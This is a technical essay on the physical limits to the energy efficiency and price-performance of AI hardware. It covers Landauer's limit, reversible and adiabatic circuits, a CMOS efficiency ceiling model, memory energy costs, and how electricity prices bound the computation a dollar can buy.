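# Physical limits on the energy efficiency and price-performance of AI hardware

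## Units of chip efficiency and the thermodynamic limit on computing

The energy efficiency of a computer chip is the amount of computation it does for each joule it uses. The chips that train and run AI systems have been getting more efficient for a long time. Over roughly the fifteen years before 2023, the efficiency of graphics processors working with 32-bit numbers doubled about every 2.7 years. Physics limits how efficient chips can become, at least if they work the way today's do. Estimates of the limit differ by several factors of ten, depending on whether they start from thermodynamics, the circuits of a silicon chip or the price of electricity. The thermodynamic estimate is the most general, and is based on the heat a computer must release whenever it erases information.

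### Units

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, and computing speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Since a watt is a joule per second, FLOP/s per watt equals FLOP per joule (FLOP/J). Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, does up to 989.4 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and Nvidia rates it at up to 700 watts. Its efficiency at those figures is about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J.

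Price-performance, measured in FLOP per dollar (FLOP/$), is the number of operations hardware performs over its working life for each dollar spent. For example, a hypothetical $25,000 chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^8 seconds (a little over three years) performs 10^23 FLOP, or 4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Including the cost of electricity lowers the result, so a FLOP/$ figure needs a note on whether it includes electricity.

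An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so a factor of 200 is 2.3 OOM. Headroom is the ceiling divided by today's value, and authors usually give it in OOM.

Precision is the number of bits, or binary digits, that a chip uses to store each number: 16 in the format FP16, 8 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. An efficiency ceiling is meaningful only for a stated precision, because lower-precision arithmetic needs much less circuitry. A simple multiplier circuit multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other, as in long multiplication, so its size grows with the square of the precision. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts a 4-bit multiplier at about 300 transistors and a 16-bit one at about 4,800, sixteen times as many. (CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all present-day processors.) Dividing a 4-bit ceiling by a 16-bit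 baseline therefore gives up to 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) of headroom from the change of format alone.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. An AND gate, one of the basic parts of a processor, outputs 1 if both its input bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Three pairs of inputs produce a 0, so the inputs cannot be determined from a 0 alone, and some information is erased.

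The heat follows from the second law of thermodynamics. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k_B ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Resetting it to 1 whatever it was before brings that entropy to zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least k_B ln 2, and surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. Hence

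Q ≥ k_B T ln 2

At 300 K, which is 27 °C, the right-hand side is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^-21 J. A joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10^-21 J for this quantity. That is k_B T without the ln 2, and the slip is too small to affect their result.)

Testing Landauer's principle took half a century, mainly because it is hard to do experiments on single particles that release so little heat. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer’s principle linking information and thermodynamics*, made a one-bit memory from a glass bead in water, two micrometres across. A laser that switched between two points 10,000 times a second held the bead in what were in effect two neighbouring wells, the left representing 0 and the right 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells, pushed the bead to the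 right with a steadily increasing force, and raised the barrier again. They tracked the bead with a camera and calculated the heat from its path and the force, typically averaging over more than 600 cycles.

Fast erasures gave off more heat than the limit. As the cycles lengthened to tens of seconds, the average heat fell towards k_B T ln 2 and levelled off there, with the excess shrinking roughly in inverse proportion to the duration. Random thermal kicks sometimes brought single runs below the limit, but the average never fell below it. The bound therefore holds, but a memory reaches it only when erased slowly. In *Energy-efficiency Limits on Training AI Systems using Learning-in-Memory*, Chen, Leugering and colleagues (2024) object that bounds of this kind are impractical as targets because they assume infinite time to finish training.

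Erasing a bit takes less energy if the reset is allowed to fail sometimes. If it succeeds with probability r, the minimum is k_B T [ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)], which at r = 0.9 is about half of k_B T ln 2. The shape of the memory also affects the energy needed. *Erasure without Work in an Asymmetric Double-Well Potential* (Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2016) reports an average erasure work below k_B T ln 2 when one well differed from the other. This is consistent with the second law because unequal wells have unequal entropies of their own, and a memory that has to return to its starting condition before each use cannot keep the saving. For a chip that overwrites the same cells billions of times, k_B T ln 2 still seems to be the right minimum.

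Today's chips use far more energy than the thermodynamic limit. Ho and colleagues list 10^-16 to 10^-13 J for switching one CMOS gate, or 35,000 to 35 million times the limit. The factor of about 1,000 that Bérut and colleagues give for silicon logic now looks far too small. Writing to memory is no closer to the limit. Chen and colleagues give energy barriers of 10^-14 to 10^-12 J for the devices they consider.

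### From erased bits to operations per joule

To turn the limit into FLOP/J one has to know how many bits an operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher, a research nonprofit, labels a rough note, does the sum as follows:

1. A joule allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures.
2. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so 8 bits disappear. Intermediate steps lose a few more. Call it 10.
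3. Dividing gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J.
4. Chips today reach about 10^13 FLOP/J, so the headroom is a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 OOM.

The baseline's numerical precision is not stated. The baseline is about seven times the H100's 16-bit figure, so it presumably refers to lower precision or a newer chip. Using the H100 figure instead would change the answer by less than one order of magnitude.

The figure of 10 is much less well supported. It includes only the bits lost between the inputs and the final output, which assumes that the steps in between erase almost nothing more. An ordinary circuit loses information at nearly every gate. The 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues describe has 16 AND gates and 12 small adders. The same layout at 8 bits has 64 AND gates and 56 adders, and if each of them discards about one bit, a multiplication erases around 120. Ho and colleagues also think that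 real chips may need at least ten times as many transistors as the bare multiplier, for control logic, reliability and speed, which would push the count past 1,000. A figure of 10 makes sense only for a circuit that recovers its intermediate results, and such a circuit is close to the reversible designs that Forethought treats as a separate case.

The second correction is for reliability. A transistor holds its state behind an energy barrier, and thermal noise can push it over a barrier of height E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/k_B T). With a barrier of k_B T ln 2, that probability is one half, so the bit stores no information. Raising the barrier to m times that height lowers the probability to 2^−m, which is about one in a thousand at m = 10 and one in 10^30 at m = 100. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 GHz. If every transistor switched on every clock cycle for three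 years, there would be about 1.4 × 10^28 switches, and keeping the expected number of errors down to one would require m ≈ 94. Ho and colleagues likewise allow 1 to 2 OOM above the minimum. Error correction or error-tolerant software could lower the required m somewhat. An ordinary circuit turns the whole barrier energy into heat each time it switches, so the energy used per switch is proportional to m.

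With n bits erased per operation, the ceiling is

FLOP/J = 1 / (n × m × k_B T ln 2)

The table uses Forethought's rounded 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule and gives the headroom over 10^13 FLOP/J in brackets.

| Bits erased per operation (n) | Minimum energy (m = 1) | 10 times the minimum | 100 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 × 10^19 (6.5 OOM) | 3 × 10^18 (5.5 OOM) | 3 × 10^17 (4.5 OOM) |
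| 100 | 3 × 10^18 (5.5 OOM) | 3 × 10^17 (4.5 OOM) | 3 × 10^16 (3.5 OOM) |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^17 (4.5 OOM) | 3 × 10^16 (3.5 OOM) | 3 × 10^15 (2.5 OOM) |

Forethought's answer is in the most favourable corner of the table. The values in the middle and lower right seem more realistic for a chip that erases bits at every gate and has to be reliable. The value in the bottom right corner happens to be close to the 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J that Ho and colleagues derive for 4-bit silicon by a different method.

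### Reversible and adiabatic computing

The thermodynamic limit applies to computers that erase information, which a computer does not strictly have to do. A Toffoli gate has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third if both of them are 1, so running it twice restores the original inputs. It can compute AND without losing information, and there is no fundamental minimum to the heat it produces.

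A computer that never erases anything fills its memory with intermediate results. In 1973, Charles Bennett proposed computing the result, copying it, and then running the calculation backwards to return the working memory to its starting state. Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* compares this to a hiker who retraces every step and removes all trace of the walk. The method requires extra steps to reverse the calculation and extra memory until the reversal is complete.

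Reversible logic saves energy only in a circuit that can also take its charge back. An ordinary gate signals a 1 by connecting a wire to the full supply voltage V. If C is the capacitance of the wire and of the transistors it drives (the charge they hold per volt), this turns ½CV² into heat and stores another ½CV², which the gate dumps to ground when the signal returns to 0. Adiabatic charging ramps the supply up gradually instead. If the ramp lasts a time t, the current is a steady CV/t, and a path with electrical resistance R gives off

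(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t)CV²

The product RC is roughly the time the circuit takes to charge without a ramp, and the formula holds when the ramp time t is much longer than that. The loss is then a fraction 2RC/t of the energy that abrupt switching would dissipate, so a ramp lasting 100 RC reduces it to 2%. When the voltage is ramped back down, the charge flows back into the supply.

*RENESIS* (Thornton 2026), a paper on software that designs such circuits, explains why this needs reversible logic. When an adiabatic gate erases a bit, there is no longer a path for returning the charge, so the gate loses the full CV² rather than the much smaller k_B T ln 2. Thornton puts the switching energy of CMOS at about six orders of magnitude above Landauer's limit, so avoiding erasure starts to save energy long before hardware approaches that limit.

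Real circuits stop short of the formula. Thornton adds two terms, a fixed residue E_0 and a leakage power P that drains away for as long as the ramp lasts:

E(t) ≈ (RC/t)CV² + E_0 + Pt

Switching more slowly saves energy only until the ramp time t reaches CV√(R/P), where C is capacitance, V is voltage, R is resistance and P is leakage power. Beyond that point, leakage wastes more energy than the slower ramp saves. Some energy is also lost, however slow the ramp, whenever a transistor turns on with a voltage across it or turns off while current is flowing. Frank (2020), in *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS*, argues that almost all published "adiabatic" designs are not fully adiabatic, which limits their energy savings, and presents one that is fully adiabatic apart from leakage.

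The main drawback is lower speed. The energy wasted per operation falls roughly in proportion to clock speed, so a chip running at half speed wastes half as much energy per operation and draws a quarter of the power. *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis* (von Hippel, 2025) describes the tradeoff as using two such chips to match one fast chip with half the electricity. This is worthwhile only if chips are cheap compared with power.

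Adiabatic circuits also take up more area. Most designs carry each signal on a pair of wires with opposite values, which roughly doubles the number of devices, and they need several synchronized ramping supplies. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026) presents a circuit for comparing two 4-bit numbers that uses 22 gates and 190 transistors. Eleven of those gates only delay signals until the right phase of the supply.

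The measured savings so far are modest. In August 2025, Ice River, a test chip from the London start-up Vaire, used around 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Before the chip arrived, Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* reported that the company's simulations pointed to 50%. The chip's logic was simple, just shift registers and adders, but it was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling supply on one piece of silicon, according to Michael Frank, who now works at Vaire. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a bare array of capacitors, at 500 MHz. If the factor is energy without recovery divided by energy with it, 1.41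 means a saving of 29%, which is consistent with the 30% figure. In late November 2026, the article list on Vaire's website showed no newer chip result.

Simulations have given more favourable results. Łukowski and colleagues found up to about a fivefold advantage over ordinary CMOS in a 16-nanometre process, at lower clock speeds and higher voltages, but they have not built the circuits.

Scaling up reversible chips may be harder than making their logic work. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen programmes that have made adiabatic CMOS test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none was scaled up to a commercially useful size. DeBenedictis blames the inductor, the coil in the power supply that recovers energy from the chip and returns it on every cycle. A reversible chip draws about as much power as the ordinary chip it replaces,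 and the saving occurs only in the supply, so a lossy coil wastes the energy the logic would save. DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors, which would suit small, cold control chips for quantum computers, but converting an AI chip like Nvidia's B200 would take hundreds of layers of them.

Superconducting circuits come much closer to Landauer's limit. A 2019 paper cited in *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) reported an 8-bit adder that dissipated 24 k_B T per junction, about 35 times the limit. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a memory bit that takes an estimated five times the limit to flip, at −269 °C. But T in the formula is then about 4 K, and keeping a circuit that cold takes energy. Even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 K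 to 300 K, which raises the minimum total energy per erased bit to exactly its room-temperature value, and real refrigerators need more work than that.

Ho and colleagues exclude reversible hardware from their estimate. They assume that chips will keep discarding their charge, because adiabatic methods would require substantially redesigning the devices. This seems a fair assumption for any forecast about silicon, given the measurements so far.

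## Estimating the ceiling for conventional silicon chips

An ordinary silicon chip will stop improving long before it reaches the thermodynamic minimum, because it has to charge wires as well as switch transistors. Ho and colleagues estimated where it will stop by adding up the two costs for a single 4-bit operation:

E = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V²

The first term is the energy for switching transistors, where Q_S is the heat released per switch and N_T is the number of switches per operation. The second term is the energy for charging and discharging wires, where C_L is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged per operation, and V is the supply voltage. The ceiling in FLOP/J is 1/E. Ho and colleagues chose 4-bit arithmetic because it gives a generous upper bound and developers can already train some neural networks at that precision.

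### The inputs and their ranges

**Energy per switch (Q_S).** Reliable switching takes 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum. Earlier published estimates ranged from 3 × 10^-20 to 6 × 10^-19 J per switch, and Ho and colleagues raised the upper end to 10^-18 J.

**Switches per operation (N_T).** The 4-bit multiplier has 368 transistors: 6 in each of its 16 AND gates, 28 in each of its 8 full adders and 12 in each of its 4 half adders. Ho and colleagues round this down to 300 because a circuit designed as a whole usually needs slightly fewer transistors. The low end of the range is 30, because only about 10% of a chip's transistors switch on a typical clock cycle. The high end, 3,000, assumes ten times as many transistors as the multiplier alone, all of them switching.

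The tenfold overhead is estimated from the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it does per clock cycle. If a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 49,000 transistors per operation, about ten times the 4,800 in a bare 16-bit multiplier.

Nvidia's newer Rubin chip allows a more direct check. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) lists 336 billion transistors, a 2.38 GHz clock and 35 × 10^15 dense 4-bit operations per second ("dense" excludes any speedup from skipping zeros). This comes to about 23,000 transistors per operation, or 2,300 switches at 10% activity. Rubin is therefore near the top of the range, and reaching the midpoint of 300 would require designers to cut switching per operation about eightfold.

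**Capacitance per metre (C_L).** On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre, and industry roadmaps show no real change between 2007 and 2022. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal. Better insulation could reduce capacitance by a factor of four at most, since silicon dioxide has a dielectric constant of about 4 and a vacuum has 1. Ho and colleagues still use a tenfold improvement as the optimistic end of their range.

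Ho and colleagues estimated the wire length per transistor (L) by attributing all of the H100's 700 watts to its wires and assuming a 1-volt supply and 10% activity. The result was 240 nanometres, about five times the 48 nm spacing between gates in a leading manufacturing process, so they multiplied future gate spacings by five to estimate future wire lengths. (The paper gives the transistor count as 8 × 10^11 in this step, but the 240 nm result requires the correct count, 8 × 10^10.) Industry forecasts in the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) put the spacing at 38 nm by 2037, which gives 190 nm of wire. The smallest transistor they think possible is 2.5 nm wide, which gives 12.5 nm of wire.

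**Number of wires (N).** Each switch charges at least one wire, so N has the same range as N_T.

**Supply voltage (V).** Today's chips run at about 0.7 V. The theoretical minimum is 2(k_B T/e) ln 2, where e is the charge of an electron, or 36 millivolts at 300 K. (The formula in the paper lacks the logarithm and would give about 100 millivolts.) At 36 millivolts, a transistor passes only four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use more energy than the low voltage saves. In one analysis that Ho and colleagues cite, total energy is lowest at about 0.2 V; according to another, practical chips need at least 0.5 V. Ho and colleagues settled on a range of 0.1 to 0.6 V.

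**Leakage.** The model leaves out the current that transistors leak when they are not switching. This leakage hardly matters except under the model's most optimistic assumptions. In older transistors it was large enough that 80 billion of them, leaking 10 nanoamps each, would waste 520 watts. Modern FinFETs, in which the gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon, leak about 50,000 times less, for a total of 0.01 watts. In the best future case, the total might be around 10^-5 watts. By comparison, a chip doing 10^14 FLOP/s at 10^16 FLOP/J would use 10^-2 watts on switching and wires.

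That argument is weaker at the lowest voltages. To keep a transistor fast at a low supply voltage, designers have to lower the voltage at which it turns on, and each 60-millivolt reduction can raise leakage by up to a factor of ten at 300 K. Leakage therefore helps determine how low V can go. If the range for V were 0.5 to 0.6 V, the midpoint estimate below would fall to a third of its value.

### Combining the two terms

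The natural midpoint of a range that spans several factors of ten is the geometric one, the square root of the product of its ends. At the midpoints:

- Transistors: 1.7 × 10^-19 J × 300 = 5.2 × 10^-17 J
- Wires: 6.3 × 10^-11 F/m × 4.9 × 10^-8 m × 300 × 0.06 V² = 5.5 × 10^-17 J

The total is 1.07 × 10^-16 J per operation, or 9.3 × 10^15 FLOP/J. The table shows how this estimate changes when one input moves to either end of its range and the others stay at their midpoints.

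| Input | Range | Ceiling at the low end (FLOP/J) | Ceiling at the high end (FLOP/J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches and wires per operation (N_T and N together) | 30 to 3,000 | 9.3 × 10^16 | 9.3 × 10^14 |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 1.6 × 10^16 | 2.6 × 10^15 |
| Energy per switch (Q_S) | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 1.6 × 10^16 | 2.8 × 10^15 |
| Wire length (L) | 12.5 to 190 nm | 1.5 × 10^16 | 3.7 × 10^15 |
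| Capacitance (C_L) | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F/m | 1.4 × 10^16 | 4.4 × 10^15 |

The number of switches per operation matters far more than anything else because it multiplies both terms. It depends on chip design, and physics does little to constrain it.

Ho and colleagues' own estimate is lower, with a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly drew each input at random from its range, evenly on a logarithmic scale. The mean is lower because E is the sum of the transistor and wire terms, so it is mostly determined by the larger one. If the transistor term is ten times its midpoint and the wire term is a tenth of its own, the two errors cancel on a logarithmic scale, but the total energy is still about five times what it would be at the midpoints. They also let the wire inputs vary together to some extent, which makes extreme values more common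 and lowers the mean a little further.

The results have a spread of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction, so about two-thirds of the draws should fall between 9 × 10^14 and 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/J.

The published table of inputs gives a range of 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/J for wires alone, but the stated inputs multiply out to 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19. Leaving V unsquared reproduces the published range exactly. The headline result of 4.7 × 10^15 doesn't seem to share this error, because with V unsquared the midpoint estimate would be only 3.6 × 10^15, and the simulation has to come out below the midpoint.

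### Headroom over current chips

The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so Ho and colleagues converted their ceiling to 16 bits. They assumed that energy grows with the square of precision, as the size of a multiplier does, and divided by 16 to get 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J. That is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J. They give a range of 50 to 1,000 times, roughly a factor of five on each side of this estimate.

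Real chips don't follow the square law very closely. Under that law, going from 16 bits to 4 should cut the energy per operation by a factor of 16, but Nvidia's Blackwell chip runs only four times as fast at 4 bits as at 16 (10 against 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s) within the same power limit. Rubin runs about nine times as fast, but much of that gain comes from a design choice. Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia doubled the width of Rubin's arithmetic units for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers only. Speeds are an imperfect guide to energy, because a chip may not draw full power in every mode. Still, a linear law looks about as plausible as a square one, since the energy needed to move a number grows in proportion to its bits. Under a linear law, the 16-bit ceiling would be 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/J, and the H100's headroom would be a factor of about 830.

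Comparing 4-bit chips with the 4-bit ceiling avoids the conversion. The next table uses Nvidia's power ratings for Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra, Rubin's speeds from Nvidia's June 2026 data sheet, and the two power settings that Chu and colleagues report for Rubin. The 16-bit headroom is calculated assuming the square law holds.

| Chip | Power | FP4 FLOP/J | FP4 headroom | FP16 FLOP/J | FP16 headroom |
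|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | no FP4 mode | – | 1.4 × 10^12 | 210 |
| Blackwell | 1,200 W | 8.3 × 10^12 | 560 | 2.1 × 10^12 | 140 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 1,400 W | 1.1 × 10^13 | 440 | 1.8 × 10^12 | 160 |
| Rubin, efficient setting | 1,800 W | 1.9 × 10^13 | 240 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 130 |
| Rubin, fastest setting | 2,300 W | 1.5 × 10^13 | 310 | 1.7 × 10^12 | 170 |

The 1,800-watt row slightly overstates Rubin's efficiency, because the chip probably reaches its peak speed only at 2,300 watts. These figures also cover only the chip. For a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips, Nvidia gives 1.4 × 10^21 dense 4-bit operations per second, or 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/J.

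Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips doubles every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a page with entries up to September 2026, still gives roughly 40% a year. At that rate, Rubin's 4-bit headroom would last 16 or 17 years, until the early 2040s. The factor-of-five spread moves that date by about five years either way. With an older estimate from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, a doubling every 3.0 years, the headroom would last about 24 years.

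But much of the recent progress has come from using fewer bits per number. Rubin arrived about four years after the H100, and improvement of 40% a year would have made it 3.8 times as efficient. It is only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient at 16 bits, and 2.7 to 3.4 times at 8 bits. Chip designers have few bits left to cut after moving to 4, so the trend at a fixed precision is a better guide to how many years of progress remain. For Nvidia's chips, efficiency at a fixed precision is now improving by less than 40% a year.

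The remaining gains would also require changes that the industry was not planning when Ho and colleagues wrote. The IRDS values for 2037 are 190 nm of wire per transistor, 0.6 V and no improvement in capacitance. With these values and 300 switches per operation, the model gives 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP/J, only 12 to 16 times Rubin's efficiency. With Rubin's 2,300 switches per operation, it gives at most about twice Rubin's efficiency.

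### The missing cost of memory

Ho and colleagues count mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. A real chip also has to fetch its numbers from DRAM, the memory chips beside the processor, and they estimate that reading one bit takes about 5 × 10^-12 J. That is enough energy for about 23,000 operations at the ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule.

According to Nvidia's current specifications, Rubin can read 19.2 terabytes per second, so at full speed it does about 230 four-bit operations per bit it reads. If future chips kept that ratio, and reading a bit still took 5 × 10^-12 J, the energy used to read memory would by itself limit them to 4.6 × 10^13 FLOP/J. That is a hundredth of the ceiling and only two or three times Rubin's current efficiency.

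Chips can reduce this energy use by reusing each number they fetch. When a processor multiplies two large matrices, it can keep a square block of the answer, b numbers on a side, in on-chip memory. Each step then reads 2b numbers and does 2b² operations, or b operations per number read. For DRAM reads to use no more energy than the arithmetic at the ceiling, b would have to be about 94,000. The block would fill more than 4 gigabytes even at 4 bits per entry, and today's processors have tens or hundreds of megabytes of cache. Reaching the ceiling would therefore require either DRAM that takes much less energy to read or far more memory on the processor.

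Leaving memory out is reasonable for an upper bound, since including it could only lower the answer. But Ho and colleagues also read their central estimate as a 50% chance that progress stops before another 200-fold improvement. If the estimate omits a large share of the energy use, that chance should be higher than 50%, unless memory improves about as much as arithmetic does.

### A lower estimate

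Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the energy efficiency of the brain, considers about 10^-15 J per operation achievable at 4 bits, and perhaps at 8 bits with some tricks. That is 10^15 FLOP/J, about a fifth of Ho and colleagues' figure and 50 to 70 times Rubin's efficiency. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, Rubin's successors would reach that level in about 12 years.

Most of the disagreement is about Q_S. Cannell puts the lowest workable energy for fast switching at about 2 × 10^-18 J, twice the top of Ho and colleagues' range. With that value and every other input at its midpoint, their formula gives 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/J, close to Cannell's answer. Cannell also thinks that chips are nearly there already, at about 5 × 10^-18 J per switch. Dividing the H100's power by its transistor count and clock speed gives the same number, but this is the energy per switch only if every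 transistor switches on every cycle. If an average of 10% switch on each cycle, each switch, including its share of the wiring, uses ten times as much energy, which leaves more room for improvement than Cannell allows. Cannell does agree that moving data uses the most energy, and estimates that fetching a bit from memory one centimetre away takes about 10^-12 J.

### Hardware outside the estimate

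The ceiling applies only to chips that compute digitally, represent data as electric charge, discard most of that charge and keep memory separate from logic. Ho and colleagues' definition therefore excludes analog, optical and in-memory computing, reversible logic and carbon nanotube wires. They did not estimate a ceiling for any of these alternatives, so their result is not evidence that the alternatives would do worse. The argument that they would do better depends on which uses of energy each could avoid.

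An electrical link has to charge a wire along its whole length, while an optical link uses energy mostly to convert the signal at each end, so optical links are better suited to long connections. Nvidia already sells a network switch, Spectrum-6, with 32 optical converters inside the package, though Chu and colleagues expect a version with separate plug-in modules to be more common. Both versions carry data between machines, so neither changes the energy used for arithmetic.

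In-memory computing does the multiplication where the numbers are stored, such as in a grid of adjustable resistors called memristors. This would avoid much of the energy used to access DRAM. The 4.7 × 10^15 figure already excludes that energy, so in-memory computing might do more to help chips approach the ceiling than to raise it. Analog circuits could raise the ceiling in principle, because they can add numbers by merging currents on a wire instead of switching hundreds of transistors. However, noise limits their precision, and converting the results back to digital form takes energy that could cancel the saving.

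## Turning an energy ceiling into a price ceiling

However cheap chips become, their owners still have to pay for electricity. A limit on FLOP per joule is therefore also a limit on FLOP per dollar. The cost of one operation is

cost per FLOP = hardware cost per FLOP + (electricity price per joule ÷ FLOP/J)

The hardware cost per FLOP is the purchase price divided by the number of operations the chip performs in its lifetime. FLOP/$ is 1 divided by the total cost per FLOP.

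### Worked examples

Ho and colleagues give three inputs for an H100: a price of $30,000 in August 2023, a useful life of about five years, and a US industrial electricity price of about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh).

1. Five years is 1.58 × 10^8 seconds. At 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the chip performs 1.56 × 10^23 16-bit operations.
2. At 700 watts it uses 30,700 kWh, which costs $3,070.
3. The total is $33,070, so a dollar buys 4.7 × 10^18 FLOP.

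If the chip were free, the owner would still pay $3,070, so the total would fall only 11-fold. Any further reduction would require better energy efficiency or cheaper power.

Electricity is a larger part of the cost for Rubin. *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that large cloud companies pay $55,000 for each chip and about $7.8 million for a rack of 72. The rack therefore costs about $108,000 per chip, including ordinary processors, extra memory, switches and cooling parts.

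Epoch AI estimates that land, construction, and electrical and mechanical equipment add $14 per watt of server power. For Blackwell systems, it estimates that a server draws 1.53 times as much power as its AI chips at peak, and the whole site draws 2.44 times as much as the chips. The last column of the table applies these ratios to Rubin at 2,300 watts.

| | H100 alone | Rubin alone | Rubin with rack and building |
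|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cost | $30,000 | $55,000 | $157,600 |
| Power | 700 W | 2,300 W | 5,600 W |
| Electricity over five years | $3,070 | $10,100 | $24,600 |
| Electricity as a share of the total | 9% | 15% | 14% |
| Fall in total cost if capital were free | 11-fold | 6.5-fold | 7.4-fold |
| FP16 operations per dollar | 4.7 × 10^18 | 9.7 × 10^18 | 3.5 × 10^18 |
| FP4 operations per dollar | – | 8.5 × 10^19 | 3.0 × 10^19 |

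The last column excludes the network between racks and includes the full cost of the building, although buildings outlast a single generation of chips. It may also overstate the power, since Nvidia describes a 100-megawatt site that works out to 2,500 watts per chip, which would lower the electricity bill to about $11,000. Nvidia presumably assumes that the equipment will rarely all draw maximum power at once.

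Electricity's share of the cost is smaller in a fuller model. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre filled with Blackwell chips costs $8.5 billion a year, including networking, buildings, staff, taxes and the cost of capital. Epoch assumes that power costs 8.34 cents per kWh, equipment runs at 71% of capacity, and cooling and other losses add 14% to electricity use. On those assumptions, electricity costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total. If everything except electricity were free, costs would fall 14-fold. Using the same three assumptions in the last column of the table also lowers Rubin's electricity share to 7%, so the two estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about power prices, equipment use, and cooling and other losses.

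### The ceilings that electricity sets

At 10 cents per kWh, a dollar buys 10 kWh, or 3.6 × 10^7 joules. Multiplying that by a ceiling in FLOP/J gives the most computation a dollar could buy if the hardware were free.

| Basis of the ceiling | FLOP/J | FLOP/$ at 15 cents | FLOP/$ at 10 cents | FLOP/$ at 5 cents | FLOP/$ at 1 cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS, FP16 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 7.0 × 10^21 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 2.1 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
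| CMOS, FP4 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 3.4 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Landauer's limit, 10 bits erased per operation | 3 × 10^19 | 7.2 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^28 |

The Landauer figure rests on the most favourable assumptions. If each operation erases 1,000 bits and each erasure takes 100 times the minimum energy, the figure drops to about 10^23 FLOP/$ at 10 cents per kWh, slightly below the 4-bit CMOS ceiling.

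Halving the price of power doubles every ceiling, but plausible prices do not vary much. Epoch AI's figure of 8.34 cents per kWh is an average for US industry, weighted towards states with many data centre projects. Stacy Rasgon, a Bernstein analyst quoted in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, uses 15 cents. Switching between these prices changes the ceiling by a factor of 1.8, whereas the efficiency estimate for CMOS is uncertain by a factor of five in either direction. Power would have to cost about 1 cent per kWh to raise the ceiling tenfold.

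The ceilings also count only the chip's own power use. If the whole site continued to draw 2.44 times as much power as its chips, the 4-bit CMOS ceiling at 10 cents per kWh would fall to 6.9 × 10^22 FLOP/$.

### What keeps hardware from becoming free

Electricity would cost very little at the efficiency ceiling. A chip as fast as Blackwell (10^16 4-bit operations per second) would draw about 2 watts and use about $9 of electricity in five years. Electricity would be most of the total cost only if the hardware cost less than that $9.

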